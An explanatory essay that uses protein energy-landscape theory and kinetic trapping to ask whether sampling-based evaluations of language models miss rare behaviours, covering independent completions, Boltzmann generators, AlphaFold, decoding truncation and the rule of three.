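# Does the energy-landscape picture of protein folding predict that sampling misses rare behaviours in large neural networks?

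## What does the energy-landscape picture say about wells, barriers and trapping?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite three-dimensional shape. Its energy landscape is a map of all the shapes the chain could take, and the height of each region determines how often the chain is found there. Biophysicists use the map to explain how proteins fold quickly and why a few stay for months or years in a shape that is not their most stable one. A computer simulation of such a protein can run for a long time without ever showing a shape that is common. Engineers also use sampling to test large neural networks, especially language models, which raises the question of whether the same reasoning predicts that their tests miss some of what the networks do.

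### Conformations, free energy and populations

A small protein is a chain of about a hundred amino acids, called residues once they are linked. The bonds along the chain hardly stretch, but the chain can rotate about many of them, so it can take an enormous number of spatial arrangements, or conformations. Collisions with the surrounding water keep it moving between them. The folded state is a small set of closely similar conformations, while the unfolded state is a vast set of dissimilar ones.

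Energy alone does not decide which family the chain occupies most. Folded conformations usually have lower energy, partly because they bury oily groups away from the water. Unfolded conformations are far more numerous, though, and a chain in constant random motion spends time among them for that reason alone. Free energy puts both effects into one number:

F = E − TS

Here E is the energy, T the absolute temperature and S the entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of conformations in the family. The Boltzmann rule then turns free energy into population, meaning the share of time that a state takes up at equilibrium:

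population of A / population of B = exp(−(F_A − F_B) / kT)

The constant k converts temperature into energy, and kT is roughly the energy available from random thermal motion, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. The chain occupies two states equally often if they have the same free energy. If one has a free energy 1 kT lower, the chain occupies it 2.7 times as often as the other, and if the difference is 10 kT, about 22,000 times as often.

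This rule describes equilibrium, the condition a system reaches once it has moved about for so long that its starting point no longer matters. The rule doesn't specify how long that takes, which depends on the landscape between the states. A well is a region of low free energy where the chain stays for a long time, and a barrier is the region of high free energy it must cross to reach another well. A state is metastable if it eventually ends but lasts far longer than the motions inside it. Biophysicists use the term kinetic trapping when a chain stays in one well only because escape is slow, whatever the populations of the other wells.

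Drawings of an energy landscape show a curve with dips and humps, or a hilly surface. The real landscape has hundreds of dimensions, one for each way the chain can bend, so any drawing shows only a thin slice of it.

### From Levinthal's count to the funnel

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal gave the problem its classic form in a talk, *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969). He considered a protein of 150 amino acids with 450 adjustable angles. Even with each angle specified only to about a tenth of a radian, the chain has 10^300 possible configurations. Real proteins fold within seconds, which is time to try at most about 10^8 of them. Levinthal inferred that short stretches of the chain form stable local contacts early, and that these contacts guide the rest of the folding.

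He also concluded, though people quote this less often, that a chain visiting so few conformations may never reach the one with the lowest free energy. In his view, the final shape only has to be a metastable state in a well deep enough to survive ordinary disturbances. He offered some evidence from the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which refolded best at 37 °C and much more slowly above that, yet stayed intact up to 90 °C once folded. Mutant forms that could refold only below 37 °C also withstood 90 °C once formed. One would not expect this at equilibrium, where the conditions that preserve a structure should also allow it to form. The slow step turned out to be the pairing of two subunits, so the result bears more directly on protein assembly than on the folding of a single chain.

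*Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, by Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, gives a simpler version of the count. If each of 100 residues has only two conformations, the chain has 2^100, or about 10^30. At one picosecond each, a full search takes more than ten billion years. Bryngelson and colleagues point out that the same argument would prove that crystals can never form. Its weak point is the assumption that every conformation is equally likely on the way to the folded state. That would be true if the landscape were like a flat golf course with a single hole. If the ground slopes towards the hole from most directions, like a funnel, the chain drifts downhill and visits only a tiny fraction of its conformations.

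For most possible chains, the landscape slopes too little or not at all. *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding* (Bryngelson and Wolynes, 1987) takes its approach from the physics of spin glasses. These are magnetic alloys in which some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, at random, so no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy. Physicists call this conflict frustration. A random chain of amino acids is also frustrated, because bringing two oily residues together drags their neighbours into contact as well, and many of those contacts are unfavourable. This produces a rough landscape with many deep wells that have nothing in common structurally.

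Bryngelson and Wolynes drew energies at random from a bell curve with a suitable mean and spread, rather than computing them for an actual protein, and worked out what a typical chain would do. In their model the number of metastable states grows with the number of residues N as exp(aN)/N, where a is about 1. For 100 residues that is on the order of 10^41 states.

Natural proteins still fold reliably, and the two authors explained this with their principle of minimal frustration. In the folded structure of a natural protein, the local preferences of the residues mostly agree with the contacts between distant parts of the chain. Energy therefore falls, on average, as the chain gets closer to that structure. Evolution has selected the unusual sequences for which this is true. The review *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* still gives this as the resolution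 of Levinthal's paradox.

So a protein's landscape has a slope, which comes from the contacts that belong to the folded structure, and a roughness, which comes from all the others. Whether the chain gets stuck depends on the balance between them and on the temperature. Write ΔE for the spread of energies among conformations that resemble the folded one equally well. At temperature T the chain mostly occupies conformations that lie about ΔE²/kT below the average energy. To leave one of them it has to climb back to roughly the average, and in the simplest approximation that takes a time of

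t₀ × exp((ΔE / kT)²)

where t₀ is the time that a large segment of the chain needs for a typical movement. Because of the square, roughness soon becomes very costly. With ΔE equal to 2 kT the wait is about 55 t₀, and with ΔE equal to 4 kT it is nearly nine million t₀.

On cooling, the chain eventually reaches a glass temperature, at which it freezes into one or a few low-energy conformations:

T_g = √(ΔE² / (2kS₀))

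S₀ is the entropy of the available conformations. A rougher landscape raises the glass temperature, while having more available conformations lowers it because they offer more ways out of a well.

According to Bryngelson and colleagues, a chain above the glass temperature has access to a representative selection of conformations, so one molecule watched for long enough behaves like the average of many. Below that temperature, the chain reaches very few conformations, and these need not be representative. In the frozen phase that Bryngelson and Wolynes calculated, each molecule in a solution keeps a definite wrong shape, but different molecules keep different ones. Watching one molecule for an hour would therefore give quite a different impression from looking briefly at a thousand.

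Reliable folding thus requires the folding temperature T_f, at which half of the population is folded, to be above T_g. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* explains that a random trap is then unstable at a temperature where the chain can still fold. Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of six artificial chains, each made of 27 beads of two kinds on a cubic lattice. Three chains had a T_f between 1.15 and 1.29 in the model's units, above a T_g of about 1.0. At their best temperatures, they folded in 16 to 23 million steps. The other three had a T_f between 0.83 and 0.95, below their T_g, and needed 52 to 97 million steps. Two of the six chains differed by a single bead, which raised T_f from 1.15 to 1.26.

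Six toy chains are not much evidence about real proteins. The T_g in these simulations is also slightly arbitrary, because it is the temperature at which folding takes about half as long as the longest run allowed, roughly a billion steps. However, an eightfold change in that limit moved T_g by only about 10 percent.

The main achievement of energy-landscape theory was to explain why natural proteins mostly do not get stuck, despite having astronomically many conformations. The theory therefore does not imply that complicated systems generally get stuck. To predict trapping, one must specify the landscape's roughness, its slope and the temperature, which can't be inferred from the number of possible states alone.

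### How long an escape takes

For a single well with a single barrier, the standard estimate is

mean escape time = attempt time × exp(barrier / kT)

The chain fluctuates within its well and occasionally moves towards the barrier. The attempt time is the typical interval between these moves. Only a fraction exp(−barrier/kT) of attempts have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier, so the average number of attempts needed is exp(barrier/kT). Every additional 2.3 kT of barrier makes the average wait ten times longer.

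The estimate is good only if the chain loses all memory of how it entered the well long before it leaves, so that each attempt has the same chance of escape. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability of an escape by time t is 1 − exp(−t / mean escape time). One barrier, or a set of similar ones, also has to dominate, and the landscape and temperature must stay the same during the wait.

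Proteins meet these conditions only roughly. In particular, the attempt time varies. Bryngelson and colleagues replace it with the lifetime of an individual conformation at the bottleneck, which depends on the roughness of the landscape and the viscosity of the water. They also show that folding is not always slowest at the top of the free-energy barrier, because movement can slow down elsewhere on the path. Below the glass temperature there is no single escape time, because molecules stuck in different wells leave at very different rates, and an average describes none of them accurately.

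### A protein whose active form is not its most stable

The bacterium *Lysobacter enzymogenes* secretes an enzyme, alpha-lytic protease, that digests other microorganisms in the soil. The cell makes the 198-residue enzyme with an extra 166 residues at the front, called the pro region, which the enzyme and other proteases later cut off and destroy.

If biochemists unfold the mature enzyme chemically and then restore normal conditions, it settles into a loose, inactive intermediate instead of returning to its active form. Baker and Agard (1994), in *Kinetics versus Thermodynamics in Protein Folding*, report that this intermediate lasts for months with no detectable conversion. Adding the pro region quickly converts it into active enzyme. Both forms can therefore exist in identical solutions without interconverting, because a barrier of at least 27 kilocalories per mole (about 45 kT) separates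 them.

That left open which of the two forms was more stable. Julie Sohl, Sheila Jaswal and David Agard answered this in 1998 by measuring how fast each form turns into the other. *Thermodynamics, Kinetics and Landscapes in Alpha-lytic Protease* (Jaswal, 2000) reprints the results. At 4 °C the active form unfolds with a half-life of 1.2 years, while the intermediate folds without help with a half-life of about 1,800 years. At 25 °C the half-lives are 70 days and about 3,600 years. The ratio of the two rates gives the ratio of the populations at equilibrium. The intermediate would outnumber the active form by about 1,500 to 1 at 4 °C, a free-energy difference of 4.0 kilocalories per mole, and by nearly 19,000 to 1 at 25 °C. The completely unfolded chain is also more stable than the active form.

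The team calculated the 1,800-year figure from a folding rate measured over days. They kept the intermediate in solution, used another enzyme, pepsin, to destroy whatever had not folded, and measured the trace of activity that remained. For the unfolding rate, they used high concentrations of a chemical that unfolds proteins and extrapolated to zero concentration. They used a disabled variant of the enzyme for this because the normal one digests itself under such conditions. Urea, a different unfolding chemical, gave the same rate at 4 °C. The extrapolation is probably the weakest part of the argument, but the ratio of the two rates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand to change which state is more stable.

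The case also shows why free energy has to include entropy. At 10 °C, the active form's enthalpy (the form of energy that counts at constant pressure) is about 18 kilocalories per mole lower than the intermediate's. The intermediate offsets this difference because it can take many more conformations. Jaswal and her co-authors suspect that glycine, the smallest and most flexible amino acid, contributes to this. Glycine makes up 16 percent of alpha-lytic protease, compared with 9 percent of its relative chymotrypsin, which folds without such a helper.

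With the pro region present, the enzyme folds in seconds. Once the pro region is gone, a high barrier keeps the folded enzyme from unfolding for months. This seems to help the bacterium, since a protein that hardly ever unfolds, even partly, is hard for other proteases to digest.

At equilibrium, fewer than one in a thousand molecules of this enzyme would be in the active form, but a biochemist who found the enzyme in the soil would have good reason to think that form was the stable one.

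Baker and Agard collected three more cases. PAI-1, a human protein that blocks certain proteases, first folds into an active form, then changes into an inactive one over several hours. They remark that if the barrier had been only 1 or 2 kilocalories per mole higher, nobody would have had a hint that the active form was metastable. A surface protein of the influenza virus appears to stay in a strained shape until acid releases it, and it does not return to that shape afterwards. The two subunits of the enzyme luciferase form only the working enzyme when both are present from the start. But if one subunit folds alone, it pairs with another copy of itself so firmly that the other subunit, added later, cannot form the working enzyme with it.

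Baker and Agard could not say how common such trapping is. Many small proteins unfold and refold reversibly, and they argued that this shows only that the folded state has the lowest free energy among the states the chain can reach. Biochemists had long taken it as proof that the folded state has the lowest free energy of all, but these experiments would not detect a more stable state behind a high enough barrier.

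They also describe a test for trapping, which is to run the system from several different starting points. If the final state depends on the starting point, the system has been trapped. If every run reaches the same final state, that is some evidence of equilibrium but not proof, because all of the starting points may lie on the same side of a barrier.

### What a simulation can miss

Molecular dynamics is the standard way to simulate a protein's motion. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers a femtosecond or two, so simulating one millisecond takes about 10^12 steps. Molecular dynamics is a local sampler because each conformation differs only slightly from the one before. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects each by a fixed rule, is usually a local sampler too. Barriers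 slow both methods because a local sampler can reach a distant well only by passing through the conformations in between.

Salimi, Ho and Agard (2010), in *Unfolding Simulations Reveal the Mechanism of Extreme Unfolding Cooperativity*, simulated the enzyme alpha-lytic protease at 25 °C (298 K) for 12.1 nanoseconds to check that their set-up behaved properly. The protein stayed within 1.4 ångströms of its known active structure throughout, less than the length of a typical carbon-carbon bond. That was the right result for a check, but the run would have been useless as a survey of the enzyme's states, because the half-life measured in the laboratory at that temperature is 70 days, about 500 trillion times longer than the run. The simulation never showed the state that holds more than 99.9 percent of the population at equilibrium.

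The group had to raise the temperature to 500 K to see the protein unfold, which it did in all five runs of 8.1 nanoseconds. At 450 K, little happened in a similar time. Heating is the crudest of many enhanced sampling methods, which speed up the crossing of barriers.

Suppose a protein has two wells, A and B, with 63 percent of the population in A and 37 percent in B. By the Boltzmann rule, B lies only about half a kT higher than A. If the barrier out of A is 10 kT high and the attempt time is 1 microsecond, the mean escape time from A is 1 microsecond × exp(10), or 22 milliseconds.

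A simulation that starts in A and runs for 1 millisecond has a probability of 1 − exp(−1/22), or 4.4 percent, of crossing to B. More than 95 percent of such runs will therefore miss a state in which the protein spends over a third of its time. These runs will still look complete, since the chain will have made about a thousand attempts to leave A, and averages over its motions there may have settled long before the end. A run would have to last about 100 milliseconds to reduce the risk of missing B to 1 percent.

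Suppose the researcher could instead draw conformations independently from the equilibrium distribution. Each draw would miss B with probability 0.63, so ten draws would all miss it with probability 0.63^10, or about 1 percent. Ten snapshots would do as well as a run a hundred times longer than the one that failed. For proteins this is mostly a thought experiment, because there is generally no easy way to make such draws, which is why researchers use local samplers.

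A single long run can also be more likely to find a rare state than a few independent draws. Suppose a state holds only 1 percent of the population but has no barrier in front of it, and the protein's conformation becomes nearly independent of its previous one after a microsecond. A run of 1 millisecond then gives about a thousand nearly independent samples and will almost certainly catch the state, while ten independent draws will probably miss it.

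| State to find | Chance that a 1-millisecond run misses it | Chance that ten independent draws miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 37% of the population, behind a 10 kT barrier | 96% | 1% |
| 1% of the population, no barrier | less than 0.01% | 90% |

A sample can therefore miss a state because its population is small or because access to it is slow. The state is absent from the data in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the population is small, drawing more samples of the same kind helps. If access is slow, more samples from the same run help little until the run is about as long as the escape time. A new starting point or a method that gets round the barrier may help more, and biophysicists have argued at length over how far many short runs can replace a long one. Some states are both rare and slow to reach. The energy-landscape picture adds to ordinary statistics only where access is slow,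 because statistics alone explains why a small sample tends to miss a rare state.

### Language models and the spaces to keep apart

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little so that the network predicts text better and, usually, follows instructions and avoids certain outputs. The developer normally leaves the weights fixed after training, so every user of that version gets the same function.

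The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, such as a question, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token or reaches a length limit. The generated text is called the completion. Because the picks are usually random, one prompt can lead to many different completions.

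In a sampling-based evaluation, the evaluator chooses a set of prompts, draws one or more completions for each, and has a grader mark whether each completion shows some behaviour, such as a refusal or a false report. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another model. For a single prompt, the share of completions marked as showing the behaviour estimates the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one completion of that prompt shows it. Some evaluations run for many turns, as a conversation or a task in which the model uses software tools, and each new step starts from what the earlier steps produced.

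If such an evaluation never records the behaviour, the behaviour may be improbable under the test conditions, or the procedure may be slow to reach it. The researcher with the protein faces the same ambiguity.

Three different spaces are easy to confuse here. The free energies, wells and barriers described above belong to the space of conformations, where each point is one arrangement of a protein chain. In parameter space, each point is one complete setting of a network's weights. Training moves the network through this space, and machine-learning researchers speak of a landscape there too, with the network's error on its training data as the height. Testing a finished model leaves its weights fixed, so the model stays at a single point in parameter space. The completions, conversations and actions that the test samples belong to a third space, that of texts or behaviours. To say that a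 model is stuck in a well in this third space, one must first specify what moves from one text to the next, and by what steps.

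## Can answers drawn independently from a language model be trapped?

When an evaluator asks a language model the same question in a hundred separate chats, the model generates each answer afresh from the prompt. A simulated protein gets stuck because each conformation is made by altering the previous one. Separate answers have no such link, so a set of them can miss a behaviour only because the behaviour is improbable.

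### Why each completion is a fresh draw

Write the tokens of a completion as x₁, x₂, …, x_T, where x_T ends the text. The probability of the whole completion is the product of its next-token probabilities, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out:

p(x₁ … x_T | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_T | prompt, x₁ … x_{T−1})

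At temperature 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, the software picks x₁ with the first of these probabilities, then x₂ with the second, and so on to the end. It therefore produces each possible completion with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. This is true even of the first completion, whereas a molecular dynamics run only approaches its equilibrium distribution as it gets longer.

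For the next completion, the software uses the same weights, the same prompt and new random numbers. Nothing from the first completion enters the calculation, so the probability of getting x and then y is p(x) × p(y). If a behaviour has elicitation probability q, the chance that n completions all miss it is

(1 − q)^n

This formula has no term for a barrier. The chance of a miss is the same whether the completions that show the behaviour differ from the common ones by a single word or share no words with them.

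The proof depends on some practical conditions. If the software reuses the same random seed, it may return the same text each time, and if it serves a stored answer or carries over notes from an earlier chat, the draws are no longer independent. If the software limits the length of answers, the draws are exact samples of the shortened texts, and a behaviour that only appears after the cutoff cannot show up.

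Answers can be drawn independently from a language model because it assigns probability one token at a time. Each step requires only a sum over the tokens in the vocabulary, which is easy to compute, rather than a sum over all possible completions, which would be infeasible. Physicists have applied the same method to magnets. In *Solving Statistical Mechanics Using Variational Autoregressive Networks* (2018), a network sets the direction of one atomic magnet after another, which gives uncorrelated samples and the exact probability of each.

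### One distribution, several samplers

Suppose a tiny language model writes only four-letter strings of As and Bs. Of the 16 possible strings, AAAA and BBBB have a probability of almost 0.5 each, and the other 14 have a probability of one in a million each.

When the model is sampled token by token, the first letter is equally likely to be A or B. After an A, the second letter is another A with probability 0.999992, and the remaining letters are nearly as certain. About half of all draws therefore give AAAA and half give BBBB. The probability that ten draws all miss BBBB is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

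The Metropolis method, a common form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, can also sample from the same 16 probabilities. The sampler holds one string at a time, and at each step it picks one of the four letters at random and proposes to change it. If the new string is at least as probable as the old one, the sampler accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the new string's probability divided by the old one's. From AAAA, every change leads to a string about 500,000 times less probable, so the sampler needs about 500,000 steps on average to leave.

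Most of these departures return to AAAA without reaching BBBB. With one B in the string, the next change restores AAAA one time in four and otherwise adds a second B. A string with two of each letter is equally likely to reach AAAA or BBBB first. Each departure therefore has a 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8, chance of reaching BBBB before returning to AAAA, so the sampler has to leave AAAA 8/3 times on average. Reaching BBBB takes about 1.3 million steps on average, and a run of 10,000 steps that starts at AAAA has a more than 99 percent chance of missing it.

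The waiting time depends on which moves the sampler uses. The Metropolis sampler could flip all four letters at once in every fifth step, and it would always accept this change because AAAA and BBBB are equally probable. Another option is to cut the string at a random place and have the model rewrite the rest. Dorman and colleagues use a move of this kind to search for rare completions. A quarter of the cuts come before the first letter, and half of the strings rewritten from there begin with B.

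| How the sampler gets its next string | Average number of steps from AAAA to BBBB |
|---|---|
| Change one letter | 1.3 million |
| Change one letter, but flip all four in every fifth step | 5 |
| Cut at a random place and rewrite the rest | 8 |
| Draw a fresh string | 2 |

The distribution is the same in all four rows. By the Boltzmann rule, each mixed string lies about 13 kT above AAAA, so a landscape with two deep wells and a high ridge between them would correctly represent the probabilities. But the ridge slows only a sampler that has to cross it. Whether there is a barrier depends on the sampler's moves as well as the distribution, so anyone who claims that a language model's answers are trapped behind one has to specify those moves.

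Fresh draws do nothing for rarity, however, and ten of them will almost certainly miss the string AABB.

The trapped local sampler in this example rejects nearly every proposal, which would soon make its user suspicious, but a trapped sampler can also appear to work well. *Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Flow ODE Sampling* (2026) reports a test with five separate clusters of probability, the closest of them about 22 standard deviations apart. The local sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, never left the cluster in which it started. It still accepted 97.5 percent of its proposals, normally a sign that a sampler is working well, because it could move easily within that cluster.

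### Networks that propose whole conformations

The previous section treated independent draws for proteins as mostly a thought experiment. Since 2018, however, chemists and physicists have been building networks that make them, and these networks do miss energy wells.

Noé, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Boltzmann Generators*, trained a network that turns a list of random numbers into a complete set of atomic positions in one step. Every layer of the network is invertible, so they could calculate the exact probability p(x) with which it produces a conformation x. Physics supplies the Boltzmann factor exp(−u(x)), where u is the energy in units of kT. Each conformation then gets the weight

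w(x) = exp(−u(x)) / p(x)

which corrects averages for the network's errors. In a simple test with two wells, molecular dynamics needed four million steps on average for one trip across the barrier and back, and about a hundred such trips to measure the free-energy difference as precisely as the network did. Training the network cost the equivalent of about a million steps. For a pair of linked particles in a dense fluid, a single round trip would have taken at least 10^12 steps, against 3 × 10^7 energy calculations for the training.

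In these tests, though, the group had trained the network on short simulations from both sides of the barrier. They did the same with BPTI, a small protein, using six short simulations started from snapshots of a one-millisecond run in which the transition of interest occurred only once. When they trained a network on energies alone, it concentrated on the most stable state. Noé and colleagues warn that a Boltzmann generator may be unable to reach some conformations, depending on how it was trained. They also showed a partial remedy on three small systems. Starting from a single conformation, they alternated between sampling and further training, and found the missing wells within a few hundred thousand energy calculations.

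The weights cannot make up for a well the network never samples, because there is no sample from it to weight. They may not even show that a well is missing. If a molecule has two equally populated wells and a network reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other, all of its samples get the same weight, just as they would with a perfect network. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) calls this a fake effective sample size; effective sample size is the usual measure of how evenly the weights are spread. In two of its test problems, three training methods each missed wells. The methods that recovered every well included a separate search for low-energy regions.

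The network in this field most like a language model is the one in Rehman, Tan and colleagues' *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026). It divides each coordinate of each atom into small intervals and picks an interval for one coordinate after another, as a language model picks tokens. This lets it cover separate wells without the thin bridges left by the older design, an invertible network, which has to stretch one connected cloud of random numbers over all of them. For chignolin, a peptide of ten residues, the sequential network captured nearly all of the wells in the reference data. On peptides of eight residues, a general version of it matched molecular dynamics on one measure of structure with about a thousandth as many samples.

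Noé also worked on BioEmu2, a much larger network that handles complexes of proteins, nucleic acids and small molecules. Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *BioEmu2*, compared its independent draws with long molecular dynamics simulations by dividing the slowest motions of each system into a fine grid of states. For proteins and protein complexes, the draws reached only about half as many states as an equally large sample from the simulations would. The free energies of the states they did reach were off by 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole, and an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes a population by a factor of about five. The draws reached every well in the three systems that the paper shows in detail, so the missing states need not be whole wells.

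BioEmu2 can draw structures independently, but it can also run as a local sampler, which takes the current structure and draws one that might follow after a chosen time. Gastegger and colleagues used this mode to follow part of the protein PUMA as it attached to a partner. In one run, PUMA folded into a helix about two turns out of place in its partner's groove, and stayed there for more than half a millisecond of simulated time before it moved into the correct position. After a millisecond, 262 of 500 runs had reached the correct position, and after 6.5 milliseconds 391 had. As the chosen time grows well beyond a millisecond, each draw depends less on the structure before it, until the network is drawing independently again. BioEmu2's timing of such slow events is still experimental, but the same network goes from trapped runs to independent draws when only the chosen time changes.

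### Why AlphaFold2 tends to show one structure

The structure predictor AlphaFold2 usually gives a single conformation, even for a protein that has several. According to Rice University's *Researchers teaching artificial intelligence about frustration in protein folding*, on work by Peter Wolynes and his colleagues, recent predictors learned to give only the most stable structures. The group got AlphaFold2 to predict other structures of the enzyme adenylate kinase by altering the model's input, a table of related protein sequences, at the places where the protein is frustrated.

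Stability is only part of the explanation. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested 92 proteins that each have two quite different folds (*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, 2024). More than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold produced both folds for only 32 of the proteins, although the training data had probably included both. Where they knew which fold had the lower energy, AlphaFold2 favoured it half of the time, no better than chance. Lee and Porter conclude that the favoured structure is mostly the one that appeared most often in the training data (*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, 2026). The two explanations overlap because the training data come from experiments, which tend to capture a protein's most populated conformation.

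So AlphaFold2 misses the second structure because it gives it too little probability, or none, rather than because it is stuck behind a barrier in the protein's landscape. A different input can change that probability greatly. Eriksson Lidbrink, Nissen and colleagues (2026) found an example with its successor, AlphaFold3, in *Several multiple sequence alignment-perturbing methods enhance AlphaFold3 sampling of alternative protein states*. They blanked out random columns of the input table for an enzyme that unwinds RNA. With the usual blank symbol, one prediction in 20,000 came near the shape the enzyme has when nothing is bound to it. When they filled the columns with the letter for the amino acid phenylalanine instead, about one prediction in a hundred closely matched that shape.

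Even a network that sampled perfectly would leave some states unseen. *Unlocking hidden biomolecular conformational landscapes in diffusion models at inference time* (Richman, Karaguesian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of barnase and barstar, two proteins that bind each other very tightly. A network that drew from their true equilibrium distribution would produce a sample with the two apart about once in 10^14 draws.

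All of these networks are meant to represent a molecule, so one that leaves out an energy well the real protein visits is wrong. A test of a language model, by contrast, studies the model's own distribution. If the model gives a behaviour a probability of one in a million for a given prompt, the behaviour really is that rare for that prompt, even if it is common in the training text. Such a mismatch would come from training, not from an error in the test.

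The kind of error seen in molecular simulation can still occur if the model is tested under different conditions from those in which people use it. A test with different prompts, a different system message or different sampling settings draws from a distribution that only approximates the one in use. The draws are still independent, but taking more of them doesn't bring the two distributions closer.

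### Image models with real traps

Samplers for some other neural networks can get trapped, as a protein can. An energy-based image model gives every possible picture a number, called its energy, and the probability of a picture is proportional to exp(−energy). Calculating the probability itself would require dividing exp(−energy) by its sum over all possible pictures, which nobody can compute. These models also have no equivalent of picking one token after another, so their users rely on local samplers. The usual choice is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly changes the picture a little in the direction of lower energy and adds some random noise.

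In *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018) mapped the wells of such models for pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels. These models have an astronomical number of local minima, which form a manageable number of large groups. Low barriers separate similar pictures, such as two versions of the same handwritten digit, and much higher ones separate the groups. A local sampler that starts in one group therefore stays there for a very long time. Hill and colleagues put two pictures in the same group if a sampler started at one reached the other when given a moderate, constant pull towards it.

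Langevin dynamics samples the model's distribution only in the limit of infinitely many steps, as *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) points out. In practice, researchers often run short chains and restart them from random noise or training pictures, so the samples depend on the starting points as well as the network. A thousand pictures from one long chain might all be sevens, even if the network gave all ten digits the same probability. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the problem gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

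The energy-landscape picture applies literally to these models, because they have an energy, a local sampler and barriers that slow the sampler down. A language model that writes each answer from the start has no such sampler.

### When the first words settle the rest

One might object that a language model does get stuck within each answer. The model cannot take back a token, and an answer that begins with a refusal usually remains a refusal. In the example with four letters, a string that starts with A can never become BBBB.

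This is true of a single completion, but the next one starts again from the prompt and picks a new first token. The elicitation probability already averages over all the possible openings:

q = sum over openings of p(opening) × p(behaviour | opening)

Suppose 2 percent of completions open in a way that leads to some behaviour 90 percent of the time. After the other openings, the behaviour appears once in a thousand completions. The elicitation probability is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.9 percent. There is about a 15 percent chance that none of a hundred independent completions shows the behaviour.

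The objection applies when the samples share an opening. Suppose an evaluator draws one opening and then a hundred continuations of it. The opening is an unpromising one 98 percent of the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases all hundred continuations miss the behaviour. The overall risk of a miss rises from 15 to 89 percent, with the same model and number of samples. The evaluator can avoid this by starting each sample from the prompt. Trapping may still be a problem in a long conversation, because each turn builds on the earlier ones.

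### Settings that remove answers altogether

The proof of independence assumed that the software uses the network's probabilities unchanged, but many services alter them. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so a prompt normally has only one possible answer. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and drops the rest. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

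Greedy decoding can produce results that look like kinetic trapping. In the four-letter example, A and B are equally probable as the first letter, so greedy decoding needs a rule to break the tie. If the rule favours A, every answer is AAAA, even though the model gives BBBB a probability of almost one half. A trapped protein would eventually escape, but greedy decoding with this rule will never produce BBBB, however many times it is repeated.

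Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove different strings from the same model. It keeps both letters as options for the first position, but after an A it excludes B as far too improbable, and after a B it excludes A. It therefore never produces the 14 mixed strings, and AAAA and BBBB each make up half of the draws. The draws are still independent, because the proof holds for any fixed rule that turns the network's output into next-token probabilities.

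Truncation depends on the probability of each token, not of the whole answer. A completion of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10^−60, but top-p sampling can still produce it if every token falls within the set it keeps. Truncation can also remove a fairly common behaviour that begins with an unusual word. At a threshold of 0.95, top-p sampling drops a word with a probability of 3 percent if more probable words already add up to 0.95. Without truncation, a hundred draws at temperature 1 would have about a 95 percent chance of including that word at least once.

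Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect, because it moves probability towards tokens that were already likely. Rehman and colleagues saw this in their peptides, where samples drawn at low temperatures concentrated in the most probable wells and could miss others entirely. Any temperature above zero leaves every token some chance, but that chance can become too small to matter.

Removing answers this way is not a problem when the test uses the same settings as users get, because the removed answers can't reach users either. But some evaluators use greedy decoding to make their results repeatable. If users get answers sampled at temperature 1, the evaluator can repeat the test any number of times and never see an answer that half of the users get.

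## How many behaviours do small tests miss because they are rare or need a particular prompt?

If completions are independent and use the same settings users get, a test's chance of finding a behaviour depends only on how likely the behaviour is in each completion and how many completions are sampled. The calculation is simple, but that likelihood varies with the prompt, and evaluators do not choose what users will type.

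### What a clean test rules out

Subtracting the chance of a miss from 1 gives the detection formula, the chance that n completions include at least one case of a behaviour with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in one completion in a million, a test of 10,000 completions has about a 1 percent chance of finding it, while a billion completions in ordinary use contain about 1,000 cases. This difference in scale is normal, because test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) and deployed models answer billions a day.

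A test with no hits does put a ceiling on p. To find it, ask how large p would have to be for a clean result to happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean completions, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300,000 cases in a billion completions. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean completions.

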